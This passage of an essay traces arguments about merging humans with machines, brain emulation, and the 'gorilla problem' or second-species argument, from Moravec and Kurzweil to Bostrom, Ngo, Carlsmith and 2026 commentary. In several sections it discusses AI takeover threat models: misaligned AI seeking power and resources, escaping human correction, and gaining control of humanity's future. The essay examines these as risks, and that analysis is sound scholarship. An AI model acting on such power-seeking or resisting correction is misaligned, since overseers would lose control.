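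The pressure on uploaded people to give up their simulated bodies comes from having to earn a living. Someone with enough savings, or a legal right to some computer memory, could keep the simulated body and accept being slow. Moravec did not say who would protect such rights among minds that found humans no more interesting than bacteria.

### Kurzweil's dates for the merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic about merging with machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that engineers would have perfected fast direct connections to the brain by 2029, and that there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers by 2099. He expected cheap computing to drive the change. Salvo's *Better Than Human* repeats his forecast that $1,000 of computing in 2029 would have the hardware capacity of 1,000 human brains.

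Kurzweil (2005) predicted in *The singularity is near* that nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and exchange signals with neurons, so nobody would have to open the skull. He expected a machine to match human intelligence by 2029 and nanobots to extend people's thinking in the 2030s. He put the singularity in 2045, when the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2007) published his article on how this technology would meld mind and machine. The same issue had an article by Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics who claimed to be the first human cyborg because he had a radio identification device implanted in 1998.

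In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He still expected nanobots to connect the brain to computers in the 2030s, though his 1999 book had predicted a fast connection for 2029.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Palo Alto start-up working on a connection to the brain that does not require surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he said at the announcement that smartphones slow down people's access to AI and that "ultimately we want to merge" them with the brain. A user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap with magnetic coils, which would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Such particles, controlled from outside the body, are much simpler than a robot in a blood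 vessel. The company was still doing preclinical work, including some experiments on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. It plans medical uses first and a consumer product later. Kurzweil's current date, the 2030s, could still turn out right, but a fast connection to healthy people's brains by 2029 looks very unlikely.

Kurzweil, usually described as the great prophet of merging, also forecast that AI would come first. He expected a machine to reach human level in 2029 and people's brains to connect to such machines some years later, probably with AI's help. For at least those few years, people would depend on the machines being friendly or on still being able to control them.

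### De Garis's objection

Hugo de Garis, who directed a project in China to build an artificial brain, thought that a merger would leave almost nothing human. In *The Artilect War*, he called massively intelligent machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and compared their processing speed with the brain's. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>4</sup> connections each, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of up to 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom, and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, would process about 10<sup>40</sup> bits per second.

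If someone attached such a device to their brain, the brain would do about one part in 10<sup>24</sup> of the processing. De Garis concluded that opponents of artilects would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect. He granted elsewhere that the brain and the machine might contribute comparable amounts early on, while the machines were still small.

De Garis expected the device by about 2020, and nobody has built it. But the objection would hold even if the machine part were only a million times faster than the brain, because the brain would still contribute only a tiny share. Kurzweil had conceded much the same in a 2001 reply to the physicist Stephen Hawking. According to a summary of that reply, quoted in a comment on niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple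 more decades.

A better reply is that doing a small share of the processing doesn't rule out having control. A thermostat uses very little of a heating system's energy but controls when the heating comes on, and the brain would have a similar role in Brin's division of labour, where it supplies the goals. The analogy is limited because a boiler can't make plans or influence the thermostat by persuasion. If the machine part can form plans and explain the world to its owner, the owner's goals will depend heavily on what it tells them. Neither de Garis's arithmetic nor the hope that the brain would stay in charge settles whether it would.

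De Garis also doubted that merging could keep the peace. Some people in his "Cyborg" camp argued that if everyone became an artilect, nobody would be left to fight over whether to build them. He answered that the "Terrans", who oppose artilects, would be horrified to see their children become alien to them, and that growing numbers of cyborgs would only make the Terrans attack sooner. He predicted a war late in the century that would kill billions. He got that number by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, which is very weak evidence. The votes he took among his audiences are more informative. When he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, they usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. A merger that requires everyone to join would have to persuade people like those who voted no.

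### The 1998 exchange about insects

Comparisons with animals had become so common by 1998 that Hal Finney decided to examine one. He considered the idea that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, in a September post to the Extropians email list. If insects understand nothing about people, it seems to follow that people could understand nothing about posthumans.

Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans is weak evidence of what happens when a creature that does understand things meets something far more intelligent. He repaired the analogy by basing it on something insects can do. A butterfly's instincts contain a rough model of the world, which guides it to flowers and away from predators. The model works reasonably well for humans, because butterflies avoid large animals and some people do try to catch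 butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans without predicting much of what humans do. By analogy, people might be able to predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding most of their thinking.

This is a good criticism of the claim that posthumans would be completely incomprehensible, but it is less reassuring about safety. Natural selection fitted insects' instincts to their surroundings over very many generations, as the insects that reacted wrongly died, and humans would not have that many attempts. Insects also breed quickly enough to survive losses that would be catastrophic for people. Even then, a butterfly's instinct to fly away from a hand does not protect it when someone ploughs up its meadow.

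Vinge's comparison avoids the first problem with Finney's. Twelve days later, in a post on a different question, he wrote that the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". A chimpanzee understands some things, so its failure to follow human affairs is more relevant than an insect's. But chimpanzees understand so much more than goldfish that the joke leaves it unclear how large a gap he expected.

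The economist Robin Hanson doubted the reasoning behind any such gap. Vinge had argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection, that humans got ahead by trying things out in their heads, and that faster computers would produce another jump of that size by running these trials faster still. Hanson replied that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without speeding up progress much. Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers could still have been too weak to affect progress. This was a reasonable answer in 1998, but it meant that nothing up to then could have counted against the theory.

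Damien Sullivan questioned how much merging minds would add. He wrote that companies already combine many minds to build airliners no single person fully understands, and that direct links between brains would mostly do the same thing more efficiently. Economists might see only a modest rise in output, even though individuals would find the change revolutionary.

Vinge's remark about the chimpanzee came in a discussion of whether "singularity" was the right word. Michael Lorrey had suggested that the singularity was only a horizon, which would recede as people enhanced themselves, so that nobody would ever reach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might see it that way, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. He compared the change to an embryo of four cells growing into a child, which he thought was too large a change to call enhancement, even though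 the child includes everything the embryo was.

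## 2006 to 2014: which should come first, enhanced humans or artificial minds

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil mostly tried to forecast which kind of superhuman mind would come first. From about 2006, writers who worried about AI asked which kind people should try to produce first. The second question is harder because anyone who recommends an order has to show that people could achieve it and that trying wouldn't make things worse.

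### Yudkowsky's bird and aeroplane

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, drafted the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that people improve themselves only in a limited sense. They learn, practise and build on earlier discoveries, but nobody has rewritten the human brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI that was good at writing AI software could rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting. A commenter at Econlib (2013) who defended the same argument thought that even simple changes, such as a hundred times the speed or working memory, would be large improvements on human intelligence.

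Vinge had called amplification the easier road because it starts with a working mind. Yudkowsky thought a working mind might be a poor place to start, and compared the task to turning a bird into a Boeing 747. A bird can already fly, so in principle someone could enlarge it in stages until it was as big and as fast as the aeroplane. But the bird would have to survive every stage without great discomfort, and anyone who could manage this would need to understand flight at least as well as an aircraft designer does, and know a great deal about birds too. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build the 747 first and then have it, metaphorically, upgrade the bird.

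The comparison is most convincing for very large changes. Pigeon breeders produced faster birds without knowing any aerodynamics, by selecting among existing differences, and embryo selection would raise intelligence in a similar way. Yudkowsky would consider such gains small, because he thought the range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a dot on the scale from amoeba to human. This is a good reason to doubt that selection could produce a rival to a superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to think selection is useless, since a team of Einsteins might find a way to make AI safe that ordinary researchers would miss.

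Software may also be easier to check. Engineers can't patch a computer chip after they have made it, so they guide a theorem-proving program through a formal proof that the design works, even for a chip with 155 million transistors. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might use similar proofs to keep its goals stable while it modified itself. Nobody can produce such a proof for a change to a living brain, or for today's AI systems, which are trained networks whose goals engineers can't read from the code. The part of his argument that has held up better is that engineers can copy such a network, retrain the copy and delete it if the result is bad, which they can't do with a person.

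Yudkowsky didn't rule out enhancement, and wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans turned up and built a friendly AI, one designed to have good motives, before anyone else got the chance. But he wouldn't delay work on friendly AI in the hope that they would. The work would do no harm if enhancement turned out to be much easier than AI, but waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier. He also wasn't sure that enhancement was safer.

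He has since become keener on human enhancement. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he suggests it as a way out, perhaps the main one, if people first manage to delay AI. He still doesn't expect enhanced humans to keep up with machines. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page that accompanies his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology, which could not have competed with the Model T.

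Part of Yudkowsky's 2006 draft supports enhancing humans first, because an enhanced human would at least start with a human mind. He imagined a map of all possible minds on which the whole human species fits into one tiny circle, and he wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

### Chalmers's case for integration

This familiarity was a large part of why Chalmers favored human-based minds in his 2010 paper. He considered four outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligent machines, which were extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration, and he chose integration by ruling out the other three. Extinction was obviously undesirable. In isolation, humans and machines would have little to do with each other, and one group or both might live in a virtual world. Chalmers thought many people would dislike this because it would mean deliberately ignoring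 progress elsewhere. Inferiority would make human lives less significant, and it might be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than people. He granted that it would be more appealing if the machines cared above all about human happiness, but he would still much rather be their peer.

Only the objection about speed concerns whether such an arrangement could last. The others depend on what someone wants from life, and a person content with the comfortable servitude Butler described in 1863 has little reason to accept them.

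Chalmers allowed that integration might come only after a separate AI had been built, which would then enhance humans, much as the aeroplane would upgrade the bird in Yudkowsky's analogy. Integration would then depend on the AI's values, which Chalmers thought could be disastrous without being hostile. He wrote that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run.

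Hanson thought that law would protect people better than trying to give machines human values. He saw the problem as an ordinary conflict between generations, in which the old can use contracts to pay the young to stay loyal. Chalmers replied that people might have too little to offer, and that the machines might have no reason to respect human law. Even shared human motives might not be enough, as the history of indigenous societies and their invaders suggests. In the 2010 paper, he had warned that the machines' own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

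His first maxim was "Human-based AI first (if possible)". If that wasn't possible, his second was to give other AIs human-friendly values. He also advised going slowly, making the first AIs averse to creating successors, and developing them inside virtual worlds.

The condition "if possible" may well not hold. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that brain emulation might be feasible within decades. Chalmers was a little sceptical and, on conservative assumptions, allowed one century for simulating cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure that matters to intelligence, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were not science. Researchers working on other kinds of AI were unlikely to wait that long. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they generally agreed that their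 government wouldn't try to prevent superhuman AI, because this would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

Even a successful emulation would be only a start. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Emulation is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Someone would have to run the copy faster, modify it, or get it to design something better. Enhancing a living brain can go further, but he suspected that it would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits. He therefore conceded that matching the machines would probably mean giving up the biological core.

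It is uncertain whether anyone would survive being uploaded. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from the 2010 paper, gives an argument on each side. If technicians copied Dave's brain into a computer without harming him, most people would say that the man was still Dave and the upload was a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying the man would turn the copy into Dave. But if the technicians replaced one per cent of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job, no single replacement seems to kill him, and it isn't clear why doing it faster, or all at once, would be different. Chalmers leaned towards survival, but he was reasonably confident only about gradual uploading and would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt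 them from new matter, and 31 per cent thought it would be death. Chalmers expected most people to stop doubting that uploads were conscious once they had friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behaved normally. That would be poor evidence, because a perfect replacement would behave normally whether or not it was conscious.

### Bostrom's comparison of routes

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, compared the routes largely by how well the builders would understand what they were building. He preferred a mathematical approach that starts from first principles, because it would force programmers to understand their system. He compared "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some principles from the brain without reproducing it faithfully, to copying a classmate's work in an exam. Brute computing power has the same fault, since it can partly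 substitute for insight. Emulation would need very sophisticated technology to slice, image and simulate a brain, but no deep new theory.

AI companies have since taken a route that Bostrom would have ranked low. Their systems are neural networks, which engineers have made more capable largely by adding computing power, without a deep theory of how they work.

Bostrom didn't expect much from brain-computer interfaces. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of his 2014 book, gives two of his reasons: implants carry medical risks, and even a safe and reliable one would leave the person with the limited processing power of a natural brain. The reviewer answered that nanobots might one day connect the brain to huge amounts of computing power, so that machines did most of the thinking while the brain supplied the goals. Vinge took this same division of labour from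 Brin, and de Garis's objection that the human part would be negligible applies to it.

Bostrom thought the most attractive path might be to improve human biological cognition first, perhaps by genetic engineering, and make institutions wiser. He expected machines to overtake even enhanced humans, and to do so sooner than they would without enhancement, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it better on balance for "a more competent breed of human" to build and oversee the machines, even if they arrived somewhat earlier.

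That judgement depends on whether extra intelligence helps more with making AI safe than with making it powerful. It may help more with safety, because builders can make an AI more powerful through trial and error and more hardware, whereas a serious mistake about the safety of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it. But a government or company that employed the enhanced researchers could put most of them to work on making AI more powerful.

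### Emulation first, and a second transition

Copying a human brain seemed to avoid a problem that Bostrom's book calls value loading. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to define happiness, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and addresses of memory registers. A good enough emulation of an adult would already know what happiness is and would care about the happiness of some people.

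*Superintelligence 27*, another instalment of the guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his doubts about this. An emulation might be good enough to do a job before it was good enough to keep the original person's values. Bostrom expected the technology to produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind before it could copy a person faithfully. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* similarly objects that the builders would copy as much as they could and fill in the rest by seeing what works, so "non-humane processes" would shape many of the details.

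A faithful copy could also be dangerous. In his book, Bostrom wrote that human nature too often shows a leaning towards evil that would be intolerable in a system about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. One reader of the guide suggested learning from elephants, which don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

The guide also covers two other supposed advantages of emulation. The first is that people have a better idea of how an emulation would perform than of how a new kind of AI would. This helps less once somebody modifies the emulation, and programmers could design an AI to be easy to understand anyway. The second is that emulation might lead to slower change, since an emulation might be no cleverer than a human, only faster and easier to copy. Slower change would give people more time to respond, but it would also make several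 rival powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom considered a drawback. According to the guide, though, the change might not be slow, because progress in emulation itself might be unusually abrupt.

There is also a risk that a project to emulate brains would lead to neuromorphic AI first. Researchers would have to learn a lot about how brains compute, and other people could use a partial answer to build neuromorphic AI long before anyone could copy a whole brain. Bostrom thought this would probably happen. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the most cited AI authors chose emulation, although 46 per cent of a group from a conference on artificial general intelligence did. As of 2026, nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

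Even if emulations came first, somebody would probably build a separate AI later, so people would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom had several reasons to expect the second transition to be safer than the arrival of AI in a world of ordinary humans. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage. Its controllers would be closer to it in ability, which would probably make it easier to control, and they might be smarter than people are now. The leading group in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference from rivals. niplav adds that fast emulations could do a lot of safety research in a short time, provided they put more effort into safety than into building more powerful AI.

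Bostrom judged that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once the second is included.

### When emulation first lowers the total risk

Some invented probabilities make it easier to see what this depends on. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the transition to emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. People reach the second transition only if they survive the first, so the total risk with emulation first is

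10% + (90% × the risk of the later AI transition).

For the total risk to be below 30 per cent, the risk of the later transition has to be below about 22 per cent. Emulations therefore have to make AI safer by enough to offset the danger they added.

A push for emulation might also produce neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose neuromorphic AI carries a 40 per cent risk, higher than that of other AI because its builders understand it less. The last column of the table gives the chance of this spill-over at which the push stops being worthwhile.

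| Risk of the later AI transition (invented) | Total risk, emulation first | Total risk, straight to AI | Spill-over chance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 30% | about 52% |
| 20% | 28% | 30% | about 17% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 30% | no benefit to cancel |
| 30% | 37% | 30% | no benefit to cancel |

In the second row, emulations cut the risk of the AI transition by a third, but a one-in-six chance of spill-over is enough to cancel the benefit. Since Bostrom thought spill-over was probable, he would need figures closer to those in the first row to justify the push. If the push fails and ordinary AI arrives as it would have anyway, the money is wasted but the risk stays at 30 per cent.

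The result changes a lot for someone more pessimistic about AI. If going straight to AI carries an 80 per cent risk and emulation still carries a 10 per cent risk, emulation first is safer as long as the risk of the later transition to AI is below about 78 per cent, so even a small reduction is enough. This fits a condition in *Superintelligence 27*, that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humans will solve the control problem by themselves. It also makes more sense for people who expect emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time, because promoting emulation is then more likely to change which comes first.

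The calculation leaves out the harm of waiting. If pursuing emulation delays superintelligence, people spend more years exposed to other dangers, and some of those alive now will die before any superintelligence can help them. The guide also reports Kenzi Amodei's argument that these other dangers may be larger than Bostrom thought. Humans have never seen a sign of an alien civilisation, so something may stop civilisations from spreading through space. It is probably not the kind of AI that Bostrom described, because such an AI would also spread visibly. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humans, waiting is more dangerous than it looks. However, humans may already have passed it, for example if life rarely begins.

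### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom all doubted that a biological brain could keep up with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed a wider range of proposals and were more hopeful about merging with machines. They counted it among the most promising options for the medium term, together with regulation and keeping AI confined. For the long term, they preferred AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like architectures. On this view, merging is something to try while others work out how to make a separate AI safe.

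According to a passage that a reader quoted in reply to niplav, the effect of merging with machines depends on the method. An artificial extension that uses the brain's basic architecture and integrates with it gradually might leave a person roughly human, with their original values. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently could change how the brain itself works. The passage also warns that even smaller differences might lead people to adopt "cyborg values" unlike ordinary human ones.

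They also recalled Bostrom's 2004 speculation that people might hand over more and more skills to external modules that are not conscious, and eventually experience nothing. The modules would make their users more competitive, so uploads who refused them would be outcompeted. Like Moravec's argument, this one depends on competition being strong enough to punish refusal. If it is right, enhanced humans could come first and still lose the conscious life that made this order seem worth choosing.

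Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred human-like architectures because they saw resemblance to humans as a possible source of safety. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's view that builders of neuromorphic AI would understand their system less well because they had borrowed from the brain. Both views could be right about different kinds of resemblance. An AI that shared human motives might be safer, but programmers are most likely to start by copying the parts of the brain that make it good at learning.

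## From 2014: the gorilla problem and the second species argument

Butler and Vinge had compared humans to horses, dogs and rabbits mostly in passing. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used gorillas in an argument about what gives one species power over another. Stuart Russell named the argument in 2019, and a year later Richard Ngo broke it into premises that people could dispute one at a time.

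### Bostrom's gorillas and Russell's name for the problem

NHBS's *Superintelligence*, a bookseller's page for the book, summarizes Bostrom's reasoning. Humans owe their dominant position to things their brains can do and other animals' brains can't, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. Bostrom added that humans have one advantage because they make the first move.

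The comparison is most persuasive about physical strength. A gorilla could easily kill an unarmed person, but gorillas have no say in whether people clear a forest or protect it. Humans gained this control despite their weaker bodies, and most of them have never wished a gorilla any harm. It is therefore not very reassuring that an AI has no muscles, or that nobody wants it to be hostile. The advantages people still have over machines are not enough reassurance either, because gorillas are still stronger than people and their strength does not protect them.

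Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, called this "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, he says that about ten million years ago the gorillas' ancestors accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Bostrom's remark was about dependence, and Russell adds the idea of a species creating its own superior. Campanella (2024) points out in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that humans would be doing this "not by accident, but by design".

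Creating something more intelligent than ourselves on purpose looks more foolish than doing it by accident, but it also means that AI developers can try to choose their systems' goals, and Russell thinks this choice is the way out. He calls the difficulty of getting it right the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In one of his examples, reported by the NZ Herald, an AI told to cure cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. According to the newspaper, solving the King Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because the AI would no longer be in conflict with people.

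That is only partly true. People would fare much better than gorillas, but their fate would still depend on the machine unless they could correct it. Russell's research aims to make such correction possible. The German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) describes his goal as AI that is unsure what people want, learns this from their behaviour and lets them correct it.

### Ngo's four premises

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called his version the "second species" argument, because humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defended the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

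1. People will build AIs "much more intelligent than humans".
2. These AIs will be "autonomous agents" with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be "misaligned with ours", meaning that they aim at outcomes people would consider undesirable and compete with people's own goals.
4. Building these AIs would end with them "gaining control of humanity's future".

The animal comparison mainly supports the fourth premise. Humans control more of the world than any other species because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology, and Ngo expected AIs to become better than humans at the same kinds of task. Ngo thought the outcome would still depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate. These conditions have no counterpart in the animal case, since gorillas never inspected early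 humans or restricted what they could do.

The first premise needs evidence about technology. The existence of humans shows that apes were not the limit of intelligence, but not that people will build something smarter than themselves, let alone when. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a better reason to think this possible, which is that computers are not bound by the brain's limits on size and energy. In answers reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Stephen Hawking told Reddit users not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes.

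Ngo drew on machine learning to support the second and third premises. He argued that many training environments reward systems for pursuing goals, and that a system's goals will sometimes become larger in scope than those it learned in training. He added that human desires are complicated and that developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

The animal comparison can even mislead people about an AI's aims. A biologist told Hawking that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favored reproduction, and that an AI might have no interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed that an AI could in principle have any goals. But he replied, citing Steve Omohundro, that an extremely intelligent AI would probably still try to survive and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve its other goals. This argument is about planning and doesn't depend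 on the comparison with animals. It is also much more plausible for ambitious goals. An AI whose only goal is to translate a letter gains little from owning a power station, so it matters that Ngo's second premise specifies large-scale goals.

Ngo was most confident that people would build such AIs, and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. He worried that he had relied too much on anthropomorphism. But he also thought that humans had succeeded because of their "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence. If he is right, the gorilla comparison is weak evidence about a superintelligence that wants very little, because humans are very ambitious as well as more intelligent than gorillas.

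Carlsmith found gaps in the inference from intelligence to control, and called the species argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Both examples suggest that human power depends heavily on culture and technology. Whether AI could gain a comparable advantage over humans is a separate dispute.

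*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes a paper that uses the gorilla problem to support a single premise, that people may be unable to control an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage" over human intelligence. That premise is close to true by definition, since an advantage that people could easily overcome would not be decisive. It is harder to show that greater intelligence would produce such an advantage, and this gap in the argument is easy to miss. Greater intelligence gave humans a decisive advantage over gorillas, but it has not given chimpanzees one over mice.

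Carlsmith still thought that building agents much more intelligent than humans was playing with fire. He based his estimate of the risk on a longer argument about AI systems that seek power, which does not rely on the comparison with chimpanzees. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. In a later essay, he reduced the second species argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second and more powerful species, and the conclusion "That's scary". He likes this version as an intuition pump for when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

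### Four animals and four claims

Writers use gorillas, ants, chimpanzees and horses for different claims. Each claim could be false while the other three were true:

| Animal | Claim | How this claim alone could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | The weaker party's fate depends on the stronger | AI systems do all the work, nobody understands them and they sometimes cause accidental harm, but people can always switch them off |
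| Ants | The stronger party does harm without malice | A superintelligence controls everything but takes care not to hurt people |
| Chimpanzees | The weaker party can't understand the stronger | A superintelligence explains its plans, and people understand them but can't stop them |
| Horses | The stronger party no longer needs the weaker | A superintelligence still needs human labour but decides what happens to people |

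The ant comparison comes from Hawking's answers on Reddit, where he wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". His example was someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but would still flood an anthill in the project's way. Hawking repeated the comparison in his last book, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). The physicist Max Tegmark makes nearly the same comparison in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

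Hawking's story of the engineer and the ants illustrates how an AI could be dangerous without hating people. But Hawking made the engineer indifferent to ants, and an engineer with a legal duty to protect them might move the nest first. The claim that an AI would be indifferent to people needs a separate argument.

In 1998, Vinge used the chimpanzee to suggest how far future minds might surpass human ones. Hawking said that machines might exceed human intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails. People will find it hard to supervise an AI if they can't follow its plans. But they can ask it to explain itself, which chimpanzees can't ask of us. An honest explanation might be enough for many decisions, even if people couldn't follow most of the reasoning.

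Writers who mention chimpanzees aren't always making this claim. Carlsmith's line that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans" is about power, like Bostrom's remark on gorillas, so the choice of animal is not a reliable guide to what a writer is claiming.

The comparison with horses is economic. In a passage that Afflictor reproduces, Bostrom describes how carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, until cars and tractors replaced them and the horse population collapsed. Human wages have risen over the long run largely because machines have complemented human labour, but he warns that they can later become a substitute for it. *Superintelligence 17*, another instalment of the reading guide to his book, places the comparison in a chapter on futures in which no single agent takes over the world.

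Tractors replaced horses without being more intelligent than them, so people could also lose their economic value to fairly narrow machines, without anyone building a superintelligence. Being useful doesn't guarantee control either. Horses had no say in their future even when farmers needed them, and the tractor only took away their owners' main reason to feed them.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

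Several prominent people who warn about AI now argue, without mentioning animals, that its aims could be dangerous. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Problem* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. They argue that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that the goals are very likely to be wrong, and that this would be lethally dangerous. Their evidence that AI won't stop at the human level includes the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best. The steps of their argument closely match Ngo's premises, but Bensinger and colleagues are much more confident than Ngo was that a superintelligence would pursue goals.

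Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes an argument similar to Omohundro's. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton said an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody meant any harm. Walsh (2026) makes the case in *AI's 'King Midas' problem* using the story of Midas and a badly thought-out prompt.

Hinton has also compared AIs to aliens. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton used the phrase while answering criticism from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Aliens may be a better comparison than animals because an alien's aims are unknown. Ngo, borrowing an example from Russell, argues that if a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people should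 put a lot of effort into preparing, even if they doubted the message and did not know whether the aliens were hostile.

Russell still compares humans with apes. He told Handelsblatt in January 2026 that if people build systems more powerful than themselves and can't control them, they will lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have. In the same interview, he gave only about a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs needed for human-level AI would come before the investment bubble burst, though he said this before most of the progress of 2026. The two views are consistent, because someone can accept the comparison and still doubt that it will apply soon.

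Other writers do not separate the claims. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, expects a superintelligence to have goals "we cannot begin to fathom" and probably no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. The first prediction weakens the second, because if nobody can fathom the goals, it is hard to say that they won't include concern for people. Cocke (2026), in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, moves from the gorillas to Bostrom's warning that an "unfriendly" superintelligence would seal our fate. The gorillas are evidence about who would have the power, but it is a separate assumption that the superintelligence would be unfriendly.

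Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that podcast guests ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has said what intelligence is. He argues that the comparison makes people picture helplessness without identifying which abilities would give a machine power over people who oppose it. This is a fair criticism of the short version of the argument, but much less so of Ngo and Carlsmith, who argue for each claim separately. Brock also objects, correctly, that software can select actions that lead to an outcome without feeling any concern for it, but those actions can still do harm, just as a dam can flood an anthill however its engineer feels about the dam.

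An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) objects that Bostrom's argument depends on a sharp distinction between humans and superintelligent machines, which overlooks cyborgs. Bostrom's book did consider enhanced humans, but he leaves them out of his remark about gorillas. Gorillas never had the option of acquiring a human brain, whereas people might be able to integrate with machines, though this would help them only if they could do it in time.

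## From 2016: merging proposed as a defence against AI

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly to give people the option of merging with AI, whereas gorillas never had the option of merging with humans. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that people should merge with machines to survive, while Vinge and Kurzweil had mostly expected people to do so because it would be useful.

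### Musk's argument from slow output

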